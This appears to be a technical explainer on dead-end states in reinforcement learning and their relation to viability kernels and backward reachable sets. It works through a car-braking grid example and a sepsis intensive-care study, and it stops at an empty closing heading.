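# Dead-end regions in reinforcement learning as viability kernels and backward reachable sets

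## States that have not failed but can no longer be saved

In reinforcement learning, a dead-end is a state that has not yet failed but from which failure is certain whatever the agent does. An agent can enter a dead-end without any sign that something has gone wrong, and may keep acting for a long time before it fails. In control theory, dead-ends are the states that have not failed but lie outside the *viability kernel*, the set of states from which some course of action avoids failure forever. They also belong to a *backward reachable set*, which engineers find by starting from the failures and working back to the states that lead to them.

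### A car that brakes too late

A car drives toward a wall on a grid. Its state is a pair (d, v), where d is the distance to the wall in cells and v is the speed, from 0 to 4 cells per step. At each step the driver changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1, within those limits, and the car then moves forward by its new speed. If d falls to 0 or below, the car has crashed and stays crashed, so the crash is an *absorbing* state.

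Suppose the car is at (6,4), six cells from the wall at speed 4, and the driver brakes as hard as the rules allow. The car goes to (3,3), then to (1,2), and on the third step it moves one more cell and hits the wall. From (7,4), the same braking takes the car through (4,3), (2,2) and (1,1) to (1,0), where it is stopped one cell from the wall and can stay forever.

It is enough to check full braking. Any other sequence of actions gives the car at least as much speed at every step, and so brings it at least as close to the wall; if full braking fails, everything fails. A car at speed v that brakes at every step covers (v−1) + (v−2) + … + 1 = v(v−1)/2 cells before it stops, and it must have one cell left over. Stopping is therefore possible exactly when

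d ≥ v(v−1)/2 + 1.

| Speed v | Cells covered while braking | Smallest d from which the car can stop | Dead-ends at this speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | none |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | none |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | d = 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | d = 1 to 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | d = 1 to 6 |

That makes ten dead-ends, however long the road is. The decisive mistake can come well before the crash. A driver at (10,4) who holds speed for one step arrives at (6,4) and can no longer avoid crashing, even with six cells of open road ahead.

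### Why forbidding the failures is not enough

A safety rule that forbids only actions that put the car into the wall on the next step can still allow a crash. At (10,4) the rule permits the driver to hold speed, which leads to (6,4), and then to hold speed again, which leads to (2,4). At (2,4) all three actions end in the wall, so the rule forbids all of them. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that a constraint that keeps the system out of the failure set one step at a time may eventually become infeasible, because the system can reach states that have not failed but from which the controller can no longer avoid failure.

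A rule that works has to forbid the ten dead-ends as well as the wall. For a car at speed 4, it allows only braking at distances 7 to 10 and every action from distance 11 onward. A driver who starts where stopping is possible and obeys the rule always has a permitted action, because every such state has at least one action that leads to another state where stopping is possible. The stricter rule removes only futures that would end in the wall anyway.

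The word "safe" can be confusing here because writers define it differently. Kuwajerwala and Chen (2020), in a University of Toronto tutorial, note that unsafe states are hard to define, since a crash is obviously unsafe but so is the state just before it. Other writers call any state safe if it has not failed. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) do so in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, in line with viability theory, and then have to add that some safe states inevitably lead to failure. The state (6,4) is safe in their usage, though not in most everyday usage.

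### Values and margins

Reinforcement learning usually models a problem like the car's as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The car's state must therefore include its speed, because distance alone would not determine where the car can go next. In the car example every probability is 0 or 1, so the process is deterministic.

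A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, such as braking at every step. The *value function* of a policy gives, for each state, the expected sum of rewards from that state onward, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ. A discount factor below 1 thus reduces the weight of the distant future. The best achievable value satisfies the *Bellman equation*:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ],

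where the sum runs over all next states s′. In words, the value of a state is the reward on the next step plus the discounted value of the state that follows, averaged over chance, under the action that makes this total largest.

An algorithm can also use the equation to find V. It puts any initial guess into the right-hand side, uses the result as the next guess, and repeats. When γ is below 1, each update is a *contraction*, meaning that if two guesses differ by at most ε at every state, their updated versions differ by at most γε. With γ = 0.9, 22 updates shrink any gap to less than a tenth of its original size. All initial guesses therefore converge to the same solution.

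Control theorists usually start with a measure of distance to failure instead of a reward. The *margin function* ℓ assigns each state a number that is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it, usually the signed distance to the edge of that set. For the car, ℓ = d − 0.5. Subtracting half a cell puts zero between the last free cell, where ℓ = 0.5, and the wall, where ℓ = −0.5, so no state on the grid has a margin of exactly zero. The margin depends only on the car's current position, so it is 5.5 at (6,4), where the car will crash, and 0.5 at (1,0), where the car is standing still.

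Sign conventions differ in the literature. A positive value of ℓ means safe, whereas the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) uses a function that is positive exactly where the system has failed. The survey's formulas therefore need a change of sign before a reader can compare them with formulas that use ℓ.

### Where the three vocabularies come from

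Viability theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how systems can evolve while respecting constraints at every moment. Aubin (1991) treated the subject at book length in *Viability Theory*, and Massiani and colleagues, like many others working on control and learning, take the term viability kernel from this tradition. For the car, the constraint is d ≥ 1 and the kernel is the set of states that satisfy the stopping formula. A second book with the same main title, by Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre (2011), has chapters on renewable resources and finance, as well as on landing aircraft and routing an underwater vehicle.

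Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, find the region by working backward from a target set to the states that lead into it within a given time, called the backward reachable set. In their example, the target contains every situation in which two aircraft are within five miles of each other horizontally, the minimum separation under US aviation rules. The backward reachable set extends many miles ahead of an aircraft but not far behind it, because the aircraft always moves forward. Mitchell and colleagues treat the encounter as a game in which one player steers away from the target and the other, representing a hostile pilot or an uncertain disturbance, steers toward it. The solution of a Hamilton–Jacobi partial differential equation determines the set.

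Mitchell and colleagues count a state if its trajectory enters the target at any time within the horizon. Many engineers call the resulting set a backward reachable *tube*, to distinguish it from the set of states whose trajectories are in the target at exactly the final time. Kuwajerwala and Chen describe the backward reachable set as the states from which the agent *can* reach the target. With the wall as target, that would include every state in the car example, since any driver can accelerate into a wall, whereas dead-ends are the states from which the car reaches the wall whatever actions the driver takes.

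The researchers involved knew that viability and reachability were linked. Mitchell and colleagues describe backward reachable sets as equivalent to the "discriminating kernels" of viability theory, and write that states inside the reachable set "may already be doomed". Alexandre Bayen co-wrote both the 2005 paper and the 2011 book. The book's acknowledgments include thanks to Claire Tomlin and Ian Mitchell for discussions that led to the first formulation of the aircraft landing problem.

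The reinforcement-learning name for these states, "dead-ends", came later, from work on a different problem. In *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) studied exploration, the trial and error by which an agent discovers where rewards are. If dead-ends are numerous and rewards lie far from the start, an agent that tries actions at random will keep falling into dead-ends before it finds a reward. They called this the bridge effect and proposed a condition, *security*, that caps how often an exploring agent may choose a dangerous action. For example, if an action has an 80% chance of leading to a dead-end or immediate failure, a secure policy chooses it at most 20% of the time.

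Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, applied the idea, previously used for exploration, to medical records. Both papers use an auxiliary value function, written V_D in the later one, which is the optimal value when the reward is −1 for entering failure and 0 otherwise, with γ = 1. It equals minus the lowest failure probability any policy can achieve, so a state that has not failed is a dead-end exactly when its value is −1.

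For the car, V_D is −1 at (6,4) and 0 at (7,4). When outcomes depend on chance, V_D can also take values in between. Fatemi and colleagues give the example of Life-Gate, a small grid world in which an agent that has entered the dead-end region may wander for a random number of steps but eventually reaches a "death gate", whatever actions it chooses. The V_D they learned from experience in this world was −1 throughout the dead-end region, except in a few states where learning had not finished.

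Setting γ = 1 lets us read V_D directly as a probability, but the Bellman operator is then no longer a contraction, and the Bellman equation for V_D can have more than one solution. In the car example, the function that equals −1 at every state that has not crashed is also a solution, because an action that hits the wall gives a reward of −1 and every other action leads to a state with value −1. Under this function, every state would count as a dead-end, including one where the car is standing still a hundred cells from the wall.

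### Nobody labels the doomed states in advance

If an agent had a list of dead-ends, it could treat them as additional failures and the problem would be solved, but such a list is hard to get. In the slides that accompany the 2019 paper, Fatemi and colleagues assume that the environment signals a failure when the agent enters it. They point out that the same cannot be assumed for dead-ends, which may occur long before the failure. A sensor can register a collision, but it can't detect that (6,4) is a dead-end, because that depends on every possible future.

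In a deterministic world, one successful stop from (7,4) proves that the state is not a dead-end, but one crash from (6,4) proves very little, because careless driving can cause a crash from (7,4) too. Proving by trial that (6,4) is a dead-end would require trying all 27 sequences of three actions and crashing every time, unless knowledge of the car ruled most of them out, as it does in the argument from full braking.

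Dead-ends are especially hard to identify in medical data, because a patient's record ends in discharge or death but does not show when death became unavoidable, and nobody can go back to that point and try other treatments. Fatemi and colleagues studied 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, of whom 1,881 died. They distinguished 25 treatment choices for each four-hour step and trained neural networks on the records to estimate how likely recovery remained after each choice. On held-out patients, the networks flagged 2.7% of those who died as having entered a dead-end as early as 48 hours before the recorded death, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%.

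These figures depend on a looser definition of a dead-end than the mathematical one. A true dead-end has a value of −1, but the strict warning threshold was −0.25. Fatemi and colleagues chose it because it kept both false alarms and missed cases low. They applied it to the median treatment instead of the best one, since estimates for rarely used treatments can be badly wrong. They caution that even the most serious flag should not count as a mathematical dead-end. The study reasonably argues that some patients become impossible to save well before they die, but it can only estimate when this happens for any one patient.

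Designers can usually specify the failure itself, such as a collision, a fall or a death. Eisele and colleagues' method takes only the failure set and some initial data from the environment as input. It learns a model of the environment and uses simulated runs to find which states lead to failure later, so the agent does not have to discover each of them by failing.

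## When the definitions agree and when they come apart

A definition of a doomed or savable state must specify whether it covers some policy or every policy, the assumptions about chance or disturbances, and the time horizon. The sets introduced so far combine these choices differently.

| Set | Over policies | Over chance or disturbance | Over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead-ends | for every policy | with probability 1 | the agent fails at some time |
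| Viability kernel | for some policy | with probability 1 | the agent never fails |
| Robust kernel | for some policy | against every allowed disturbance | the agent never fails |
| Backward reachable tube, "some control" version | for some policy | none in the basic definition | the agent reaches the target within the horizon |
| Backward reachable tube, "every control" version | for every policy | none in the basic definition | the agent reaches the target within the horizon |

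The table's definition of the viability kernel comes from *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025). The dynamics in that paper are deterministic, so the definition needs the words "with probability 1" only because policies may choose actions at random.

### Without chance, the match is exact

Write F for the failure set and s_t for the state at time t. A state is in the viability kernel when

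there is a policy such that, for all t, s_t ∉ F.

A state is therefore outside the kernel when

for every policy, there is a t such that s_t ∈ F.

For a state that has not failed, the second line is the definition of a dead-end. So the non-failed states outside the kernel are exactly the dead-ends.

Allowing random policies does not change whether the agent can avoid failure. If a random policy avoids failure with probability 1, at least one of the action sequences it can produce avoids failure, and the agent could follow that sequence instead. If every sequence fails, choosing among them at random also fails.

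The proof uses determinism once, to show that two conditions on failure probability are equivalent. A state is outside the kernel when every policy has a failure probability *above 0*, whereas it is a dead-end when every policy has a failure probability *equal to 1*. In a deterministic system, a fixed sequence of actions either fails or does not, so the two conditions coincide. In a stochastic system, the failure probability can lie between 0 and 1, so a state can be outside the kernel without being a dead-end.

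Some systems can recover from failure, such as a robot that briefly exceeds a speed limit. Massiani and colleagues allow for this by checking for failure only from the step after the initial state, so a failed state from which the system can recover can belong to both the failure set and the kernel. A trajectory that leaves the kernel can return only through the failure set. The equivalence still holds because it concerns only states that have not failed.

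### Two sets called "backward reachable"

On a road 20 cells long with the wall as the target, each of the 100 states that have not crashed can lead to the wall under some sequence of actions, but only the ten dead-ends lead to it under every sequence. Both sets of states are backward reachable tubes of the wall.

*Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2016) distinguishes *maximal* backward reachable sets and tubes, which the controller acts to make as large as possible, from *minimal* ones, which it acts to make as small as possible. The maximal version suits a target that the controller is meant to reach, such as a runway. If the horizon is long enough, dead-ends and failures together form the minimal tube of the failure set.

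In a computation, the difference is whether to take a minimum or a maximum over actions. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) gives the rule of thumb that "there exists a control" becomes a minimum and "for all controls" becomes a maximum. From (7,4), a driver who minimizes the lowest margin ℓ drives into the wall and gets a negative value, while a driver who maximizes it stops one cell short and gets 0.5. So the state is in the maximal tube but not in the minimal one.

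Few writers add the word "maximal" or "minimal", so readers can rarely tell from the name alone which set they mean. In *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021), the backward reachable tube of the unsafe set is the complement of the viability kernel, which is the meaning relevant to dead-ends. *Comparison between safety methods control barrier function vs. reachability analysis* (2021) mentions "robust inevitable backward reachable tube" as another name in the literature. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) uses "robustly controlled backward reachable tube" for the states from which one player can bring the other to the target no matter what the other does.

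Li, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Infinite-Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead use "backward reachable set" for the states from which a controller *can* reach the target. Their example is two aircraft that could collide if they aren't controlled properly, which is a weaker claim than that a collision is unavoidable. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Viability Analysis of Constrained Waste-to-Energy Systems under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2025), the backward reachable set contains the states from which an operator can respect every constraint and finish in a desired target, and it coincides with a viability kernel. An operator would want to be inside that set but outside the tube in *HJ-Gauss*. To tell which set a writer means, a reader has to check whether the definition holds for some control or for every control, and whether the controller wants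 to reach the target.

### A brake that sometimes fails

Now suppose each braking attempt fails independently with probability 0.1. When an attempt fails, the car moves forward at the same speed as before.

The state (6,4) is still a dead-end, because the car crashes from there even with perfect brakes, and a failed brake only brings it to the wall sooner. From (7,4) the car has no cell to spare, so it needs four successful brakes in a row. If the first attempt fails, the car arrives at (3,4), and if the second fails, at (1,3); both are dead-ends. If the third or fourth fails, the car hits the wall immediately. The crash probability is therefore 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.344, and no policy can lower it, because any action other than braking leads from (7,4) to (3,4).

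Braking at every step remains the best policy at other distances too, since extra speed never helps. Let p(d, v) be the crash probability under full braking from distance d and speed v. It satisfies

p(d, v) = 0.9 p(d − v + 1, v − 1) + 0.1 p(d − v, v),

with p = 1 once the car has hit the wall and p = 0 once it has stopped short of it. At speed 4 this gives:

| Distance at speed 4 | Lowest achievable crash probability |
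|---|---|
| 6 or less | 1 |
| 7 | 0.344 |
| 8 | 0.278 |
| 9 | 0.206 |
| 10 | 0.133 |
| 11 | 0.054 |
| 12 | 0.039 |
| 15 | 0.007 |
| 19 | 0.0007 |

The large drop between 10 and 11 cells comes from the first attempt to brake. If that attempt fails at distance 10, the car moves to (6,4), where it can no longer avoid the crash. If it fails at distance 11, the car moves to (7,4), where it still has a chance to avoid the crash.

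No moving car is completely safe, however far it is from the wall. At speed 1 and distance 100, the brakes would have to fail 100 times in a row to cause a crash, which has a nonzero probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The states now fall into three groups: the ten dead-ends, where a crash is certain; the stationary states, where the driver can avoid one with certainty; and a band between them of all other moving states.

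The dead-end value function V_D is minus the lowest achievable failure probability, so it differs between states in this band. It is −0.344 at (7,4) and −0.007 at (15,4). The viability kernel with the "probability 1" condition consists of the stationary states, so it excludes the whole band. State (7,4) is outside the kernel, and so is a car creeping forward a thousand cells from the wall.

In the worst case, too, only the stationary states are safe. An opponent who decides whether the brake works at each attempt can make every attempt fail, so every moving car crashes.

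The definitions agree beyond this example whenever each step has finitely many possible outcomes. If a policy fails on some possible run, it does so after finitely many steps, and that sequence of steps has a probability above zero. A policy that avoids failure with probability 1 therefore avoids it on every possible run. Conversely, a policy that avoids failure on every possible run fails with probability 0.

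### A risk tolerance or a list of disturbances

A useful safe set for this car requires a compromise, such as accepting some risk and keeping the states where V_D is above a threshold. With a tolerance of 5%, the car may travel at speed 4 at distances of 12 or more; with 1%, at distances of 15 or more.

The other option is to keep the worst-case requirement but limit which disturbances are allowed. The *robust kernel* is then the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure against every allowed disturbance. Li and colleagues define it using a game in which the disturbance can depend on the agent's current action but not on its future ones.

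Suppose the engineer allows for at most k failed brakes before the car stops. A failure at speed u costs u extra cells, so the most damaging time for all k failures is at the start, while the car is fastest. The car is in the robust kernel when

d ≥ v(v−1)/2 + kv + 1.

| Brake failures allowed for | Smallest distance in the robust kernel at speed 4 | Crash probability there, if each attempt fails with probability 0.1 |
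|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 34.4% |
| 1 | 11 | 5.4% |
| 2 | 15 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 19 | 0.07% |
| no limit | none | |

The guarantee in the middle column holds only if there are at most k failures. It doesn't include the probability of more than k failures, and the formula doesn't determine which k the engineer should choose. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Estimation in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, 2024) describes the states outside the safe set as those where the system "may be forced into the failure set despite best-case efforts". This is a weaker claim than saying the system will fail. For example, the state (10,4) is outside the robust kernel for k = 1, but a driver who brakes there avoids the wall 87% of the time.

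Probabilities also depend on assumptions. The 0.07% in the table assumes that brake failures are independent, which is hard to defend if ice or a leaking brake line causes them. If a brake never works again after it fails, a driver at speed 4 needs four successes in a row from any distance, so the crash probability is 34.4% at 7, 19 or 1,000 cells.

Another weakness of a threshold on V_D is that the agent may be unable to stay above it. At (12,4) the crash probability is 3.9%, within a 5% tolerance, but if the first brake fails, the car arrives at (8,4), where the probability is 27.8%. V_D at a state is an average over what can happen next, so some outcomes are usually worse than the state itself. The set of states above the threshold is therefore not in general a controlled invariant set, which is a set the agent can stay inside forever by choosing suitable actions. The tolerance also applies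 to each attempt separately, so a driver who takes twenty independent 5% risks has a 64% chance of crashing.

### Thresholds at the bedside

In intensive care nobody can state the failure probabilities exactly or list every possible disturbance, so a search for dead-ends has to work with estimates and a threshold. Fatemi and colleagues start by splitting the risk of a single treatment into three parts. If Q_D(s, a) is the value of giving treatment a in state s and treating optimally afterwards, then

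−Q_D(s, a) = P_D + F_D + M_D,

where P_D is the probability that the treatment leads to a dead-end, F_D the probability of immediate death, and M_D the probability of dying later even though neither has happened and every later treatment is optimal. For braking at (7,4), P_D is 0.1, F_D is 0 and M_D is 0.9 × 0.271 = 0.244, which again add up to 0.344.

The study proves that some threshold between −1 and 0 separates the treatments that lead with certainty to death or a dead-end from all the others. In the car example, a threshold of −0.5 would separate the dead-ends from the savable states perfectly, because no savable state has a value below −0.344. In medicine, nobody knows how wide the gap is, and the values are estimates. The study's strict threshold of −0.25 would flag all ten dead-ends in the car example, but also (7,4), (8,4) and (4,3), which the driver can usually survive.

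Fatemi and colleagues also define *rescue* states, from which some course of treatment leads to recovery with probability 1. A second network estimates V_R, the highest achievable probability of recovery. If every stay ends in either discharge or death, V_R equals 1 + V_D, so the two networks estimate the same quantity and can be used to check each other. A "red" flag for a patient's state requires an estimated V_D below −0.25 and an estimated V_R below 0.75. The "yellow" thresholds are −0.15 and 0.85.

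The data came from the 19,611 sepsis patients described above. The networks learned from 75% of them, and the reported results come from a held-out 20%, of whom 2,660 survived and 282 died. In that group:

- 24 hours before death, more than 12% of the treatments given to patients who died were under a red flag, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%.
- 32.6% of the patients who died stayed under a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of those who survived.
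- 13.9% of the patients who died were under a red flag throughout their last eight hours.
- 89.3% of the patients who died had no flag at all in their first eight hours, so most of them did not arrive in a state that the networks considered hopeless.

The study also compared 74 patients who died with 77 who survived, over the hours around their first flag. The two groups had similar estimated values and similar scores on a standard measure of organ failure beforehand. The estimates began to fall four to eight hours before the flag, and the treatments patients received scored clearly worse than the best fifth of the options. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that treatment choices may have helped push some patients into dead-ends. The records are consistent with this but can't establish it, because doctors choose treatments partly based on signs that a database does not contain.

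The low false-positive rates can be misleading because survivors outnumbered patients who died by more than nine to one in the held-out group. The 2.7% of dying patients flagged 48 hours before death, reported earlier, amounts to at most seven people. If the same ratio of survivors to deaths held among patients still in intensive care at that point, a false-positive rate of 0.2% would mean that roughly two in five flagged patients survived and so were not in a dead-end.

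The definition of death also matters. The study treated the last entry in a deceased patient's record as the time of death, though it may come hours or days before biological death. These deaths include cases where staff disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment. A network trained on them may learn in part to predict when people give up on treatment, rather than when no treatment could have worked. Fatemi and colleagues did not test the method on another hospital's data or ask clinicians to review the treatments it advised against.

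### Probability in place of a yes or no

The reachability value is the lowest margin along the trajectory, so it does not carry over directly to stochastic environments, where one policy can produce many trajectories from the same state. Ganai and colleagues note in their survey that the corresponding value, the largest violation along a trajectory, is not well defined in that case.

Averaging the lowest margin does not solve the problem. From (7,4) under full braking, the lowest margin is 0.5 with probability 0.656 and, if every crash counts as −0.5, it is −0.5 with probability 0.344. The average is +0.156, so the state appears safe even though the car crashes about one time in three.

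In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) therefore replace the margin with a probability. Their method, RESPO, uses a function φ, the probability that a policy ever violates the constraint. φ is 1 at a state already in violation and otherwise the average of φ over the next states. A policy's *feasible set* is the set of states where φ is exactly 0. They consider a yes-or-no membership test too conservative when outcomes are random, because in much of the state space even the best policy has some probability of a violation. So RESPO uses the safest policy's φ to weight its objective. At (7,4), the weights would be 0.656 on reward and 0.344 on reducing violations.

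RESPO's "safest policy" minimises the expected discounted cost of violations, which does not always minimise the probability of a violation. Suppose a driver can either scrape a kerb for certain, at a cost of 1, or take a 10% chance of a collision that costs 100. Scraping the kerb has the lower expected cost, so φ is 1. If both events count as failures, V_D is −0.1, because the other option has only a 10% chance of failure. φ and V_D measure the same thing only when the policy that minimises cost also minimises the chance of failure.

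In *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) define the safety value as the highest achievable probability of never violating the constraint, which is 1 + V_D when a violation counts as failure. Their agents must adapt to a task they cannot identify in advance, so the state includes an agent's beliefs about the task as well as its physical situation. If a driver at (7,4) thinks it equally likely that the brakes are perfect or that they fail one time in ten, the crash probability is half of 0.344, or 0.172. The same position and speed can be more or less safe depending on what the driver believes about the brakes.

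Their agent follows its ordinary policy unless the estimated safety value of the next action is below 1 − δ, in which case a second policy, trained only for safety, takes over. They describe δ as a small constant for numerical stability, but it is also a risk tolerance, because the agent may take any action with an estimated chance of violation up to δ. They report close to zero violations in tests with a simulated running robot, each repeated with three random seeds.

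They train with a discounted version of the safety value because the undiscounted equation is generally not a contraction. The discounted value is the probability of staying safe until an episode ends, if the episode has a fixed chance 1 − γ of ending after each step. Discounting makes distant failures look less serious. A dead-end that fails after exactly N steps has a discounted safety value of 1 − γᴺ. With γ = 0.99, that is 0.03 for a dead-end three steps from failure and 0.95 for one 300 steps away.

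### How long the agent has to survive

A fixed horizon has a similar effect. A two-step check of the original car, with reliable brakes, would count (6,4) as safe, because the crash comes on the third step. A three-step check finds all ten dead-ends. Lengthening the horizon can only remove states from the safe set, so a horizon that is too short counts some dead-ends as safe. One reason Li and colleagues give for using an infinite horizon is that it is hard to predict how long a finite one must be for complex or uncertain systems.

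For a deterministic system with finitely many states, some finite horizon is always enough. If there are n dead-ends, every trajectory that starts in one fails within n steps. A trajectory that lasted longer would visit some dead-end twice, and the agent could repeat that loop forever without failing, so that state would not be a dead-end.

With infinitely many states, there may be no finite horizon long enough to identify every dead-end. Suppose the state is a number x that doubles at every step whatever the agent does, and the system fails when x reaches or exceeds 1. Starting from 1/2ⁿ, it fails after n steps, so every positive starting point below 1 is a dead-end, but the number of steps before failure has no upper bound.

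If an agent has infinitely many actions available at a state, that state can be a dead end that no finite-horizon check detects. Suppose the agent's first action is to pick any whole number, and it fails after that many steps. It is certain to fail, but it can survive past any finite horizon by picking a large enough number, so a check with that horizon would pass the state.

Chance removes the bound on the time to failure even in a small world. In the Life-Gate grid world, an agent in the dead-end region moves one cell toward the death gate with probability 0.7 at each step and otherwise stays put. It reaches the gate with probability 1, but no number of steps guarantees arrival. From four moves away, a four-step calculation gives a failure probability of only 0.7⁴, or about 0.24. Fatemi and colleagues assume that from every state at least one trajectory has some chance of ending, but this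 assumption doesn't limit how long the trajectory takes to end.

An infinite horizon has the opposite problem when a small risk never goes away. If an agent faces an unavoidable 0.1% chance of failure at each step, it fails within 100 steps with probability 9.5% and within 1,000 steps with probability 63%. Over unlimited time the probability is 1, so V_D is −1 everywhere and every state counts as a dead-end. The car avoids this only because it can stop and stay stopped. An aircraft in turbulence can't do the same until it lands, so the useful quantity for the flight is the probability of failing before landing.

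## Finding the region by working backward from failure

Looking three steps ahead is enough to find all ten dead-ends in the car example, but trying every sequence of actions is slow. Each state has 27 possible sequences over three steps and 59,049 over ten. Working backward from the failures takes much less computation, because each round looks only one step ahead and reuses the previous round's results.

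The procedure treats safety as a yes-or-no property. It starts by keeping every state that has not failed. In each round it then drops any state from which no action leads to another kept state. If K₀ is the set of non-failed states and Kₖ is the set left after k rounds, then

Kₖ₊₁ = { s in Kₖ : some action leads from s into Kₖ with probability 1 }.

With reliable brakes, the car example takes three rounds. Speeds 0 and 1 lose no states.

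| Round | Smallest distance kept at speed 2 | At speed 3 | At speed 4 | Dead-ends removed in this round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 0 |

The first round removes states where every action makes the car hit the wall immediately, such as (3,4), since even a braking car moves three cells from there. The second removes (3,3), because braking leads to (1,2), which the first round removed. The third removes (6,4), because braking leads to (3,3).

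A state survives k rounds exactly when the agent can avoid failure for k steps. Stopping early, after k rounds, therefore leaves the whole viability kernel plus every dead-end from which the agent can delay failure beyond step k. All the resulting errors are dangerous, because they treat dead-ends as safe. For example, stopping after the second round would misclassify (6,4) as safe.

The procedure has finished once a round removes nothing, because every remaining state then has an action that leads to another remaining state. A system with finitely many states always reaches this point, but it can take many rounds. If each braking attempt fails one time in ten, the first round removes (1,1), the second removes (2,1), and a car at distance 100 and speed 1 stays in the set until round 100. On an endless road, some moving cars remain after any number of rounds, although none of them belongs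 to the kernel.

### When the rounds converge

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the sets shrink to the viability kernel under three conditions:

- K₀ is closed, meaning that it contains its own boundary points.
- The set of actions is nonempty and compact. For actions described by a list of real numbers, compact means closed and bounded.
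- The distribution of the next state varies continuously with the current state and action, in the technical sense of weak continuity.

The kernel is then the intersection of all the sets Kₖ. It is also the largest controlled invariant set inside K₀, and another round leaves it unchanged.

The three conditions exclude states that pass every finite check only by using a different action for each horizon. For example, suppose an agent picks any whole number and fails after that many steps. It can survive for any finite number of steps, but no single choice lets it survive forever. Its set of actions is not compact because whole numbers have no upper bound. Under the three conditions, the actions that work for k steps form a nonempty compact set that contains the set for k + 1 steps, so at least one action belongs to all of these sets.

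With finitely many actions, as in the car example, a simpler argument is enough. If a state survives every round, at least one of its actions must work in infinitely many rounds. An action that works in one round also works in all earlier ones, because the earlier sets contain the later ones. This action therefore works in every round.

The theorem does not limit the number of rounds. Suppose a nonnegative number x doubles at every step, and failure occurs once x exceeds 1. After k rounds, every x from 0 to 1/2ᵏ remains, but the kernel contains only x = 0, so the sets converge to the kernel but never reach it in a finite number of rounds.

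Memory is usually a bigger obstacle than the number of rounds. The car on a 20-cell road has only 100 states, but each continuous variable added to a grid multiplies the number of points. To compute a reference solution for a simulated car with two position coordinates and a heading, Wang and Zhang used a grid of 91 × 91 × 40, or 331,240 points. A grid with six variables and 50 points for each would have more than 15 billion. Researchers therefore try to learn the region from samples, and writing the recursion as an equation helps with this.

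### A Bellman equation with too many solutions

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, study such an equation for deterministic systems with finitely many actions. A *safety critic* is a function that scores how safe an action is in a given state. In their version the score can only be yes or no. Let m(s) be 1 if state s has not failed and 0 if it has. Let B(s, a) be 1 if the agent can take action a in state s and still avoid failure forever, and 0 otherwise. Then

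B(s, a) = m(s) · max over a′ of B(s′, a′),

where s′ is the state that follows. In words, an action is safe if the current state has not failed and the next state offers at least one safe action. Castellano and colleagues use the opposite labels, with 1 for unsafe, so their equation has a minimum where this one has a maximum.

If an algorithm starts with B = 1 everywhere and applies the right-hand side repeatedly, it gets the sets K₀, K₁, K₂ and so on. Another starting point can give a different result. For example, B = 0 everywhere also solves the equation, because the largest of several zeros is zero, but this solution classifies every state as unsafe.

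The update is therefore not a contraction. A contraction would bring the correct function and the "everything is unsafe" function closer together, but the update leaves both unchanged, so they still differ by 1 at every safe state-action pair.

The car has other solutions too. Pick any distance D from 1 to 20, and count an action as safe if the car can still stop at least D cells from the wall afterward. The corresponding set of states is

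d ≥ v(v−1)/2 + D,

and the equation holds for every such D. With D = 1, the set is the viability kernel. With D = 5, the solution treats the last four cells before the wall as if they were part of it. A car parked at distance 3 then counts as unsafe, and nothing in the equation contradicts this, because the car cannot reverse to distance 5. Together with "everything is unsafe", the 20-cell road has 21 solutions.

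Castellano and colleagues prove that all solutions except "everything is unsafe" have useful properties. Let C be the set of states with at least one action that the solution marks as safe. Then:

- C is a controlled invariant set that contains no failures.
- The agent cannot enter C from outside.
- Any policy that takes only actions marked safe keeps the agent in C forever.

The proof applies the equation one step at a time. If an action at a state in C is marked safe, the next state must also have an action marked safe, so it is in C too. If an action could take the agent into C from a non-failed state outside it, that action would be safe by the equation, so the state would already be in C.

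Castellano and colleagues call these sets maximal, meaning only that no outside state can reach them. For the car, all twenty sets are maximal in this sense, but the one with D = 1 is the largest. Using one of the others would forbid some states that the car could safely occupy, but it would not cause a crash.

Knowing that a state is safe eliminates some of the solutions. If an engineer knows that a car parked ten cells from the wall is safe, D cannot exceed 10, and "everything is unsafe" is impossible. Every state from which the car can reach that parking spot must also be safe. To be sure that D = 1, the engineer would have to know that a state at the edge of the kernel is safe, such as (1,0) or (7,4).

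### Starting from states known to be safe

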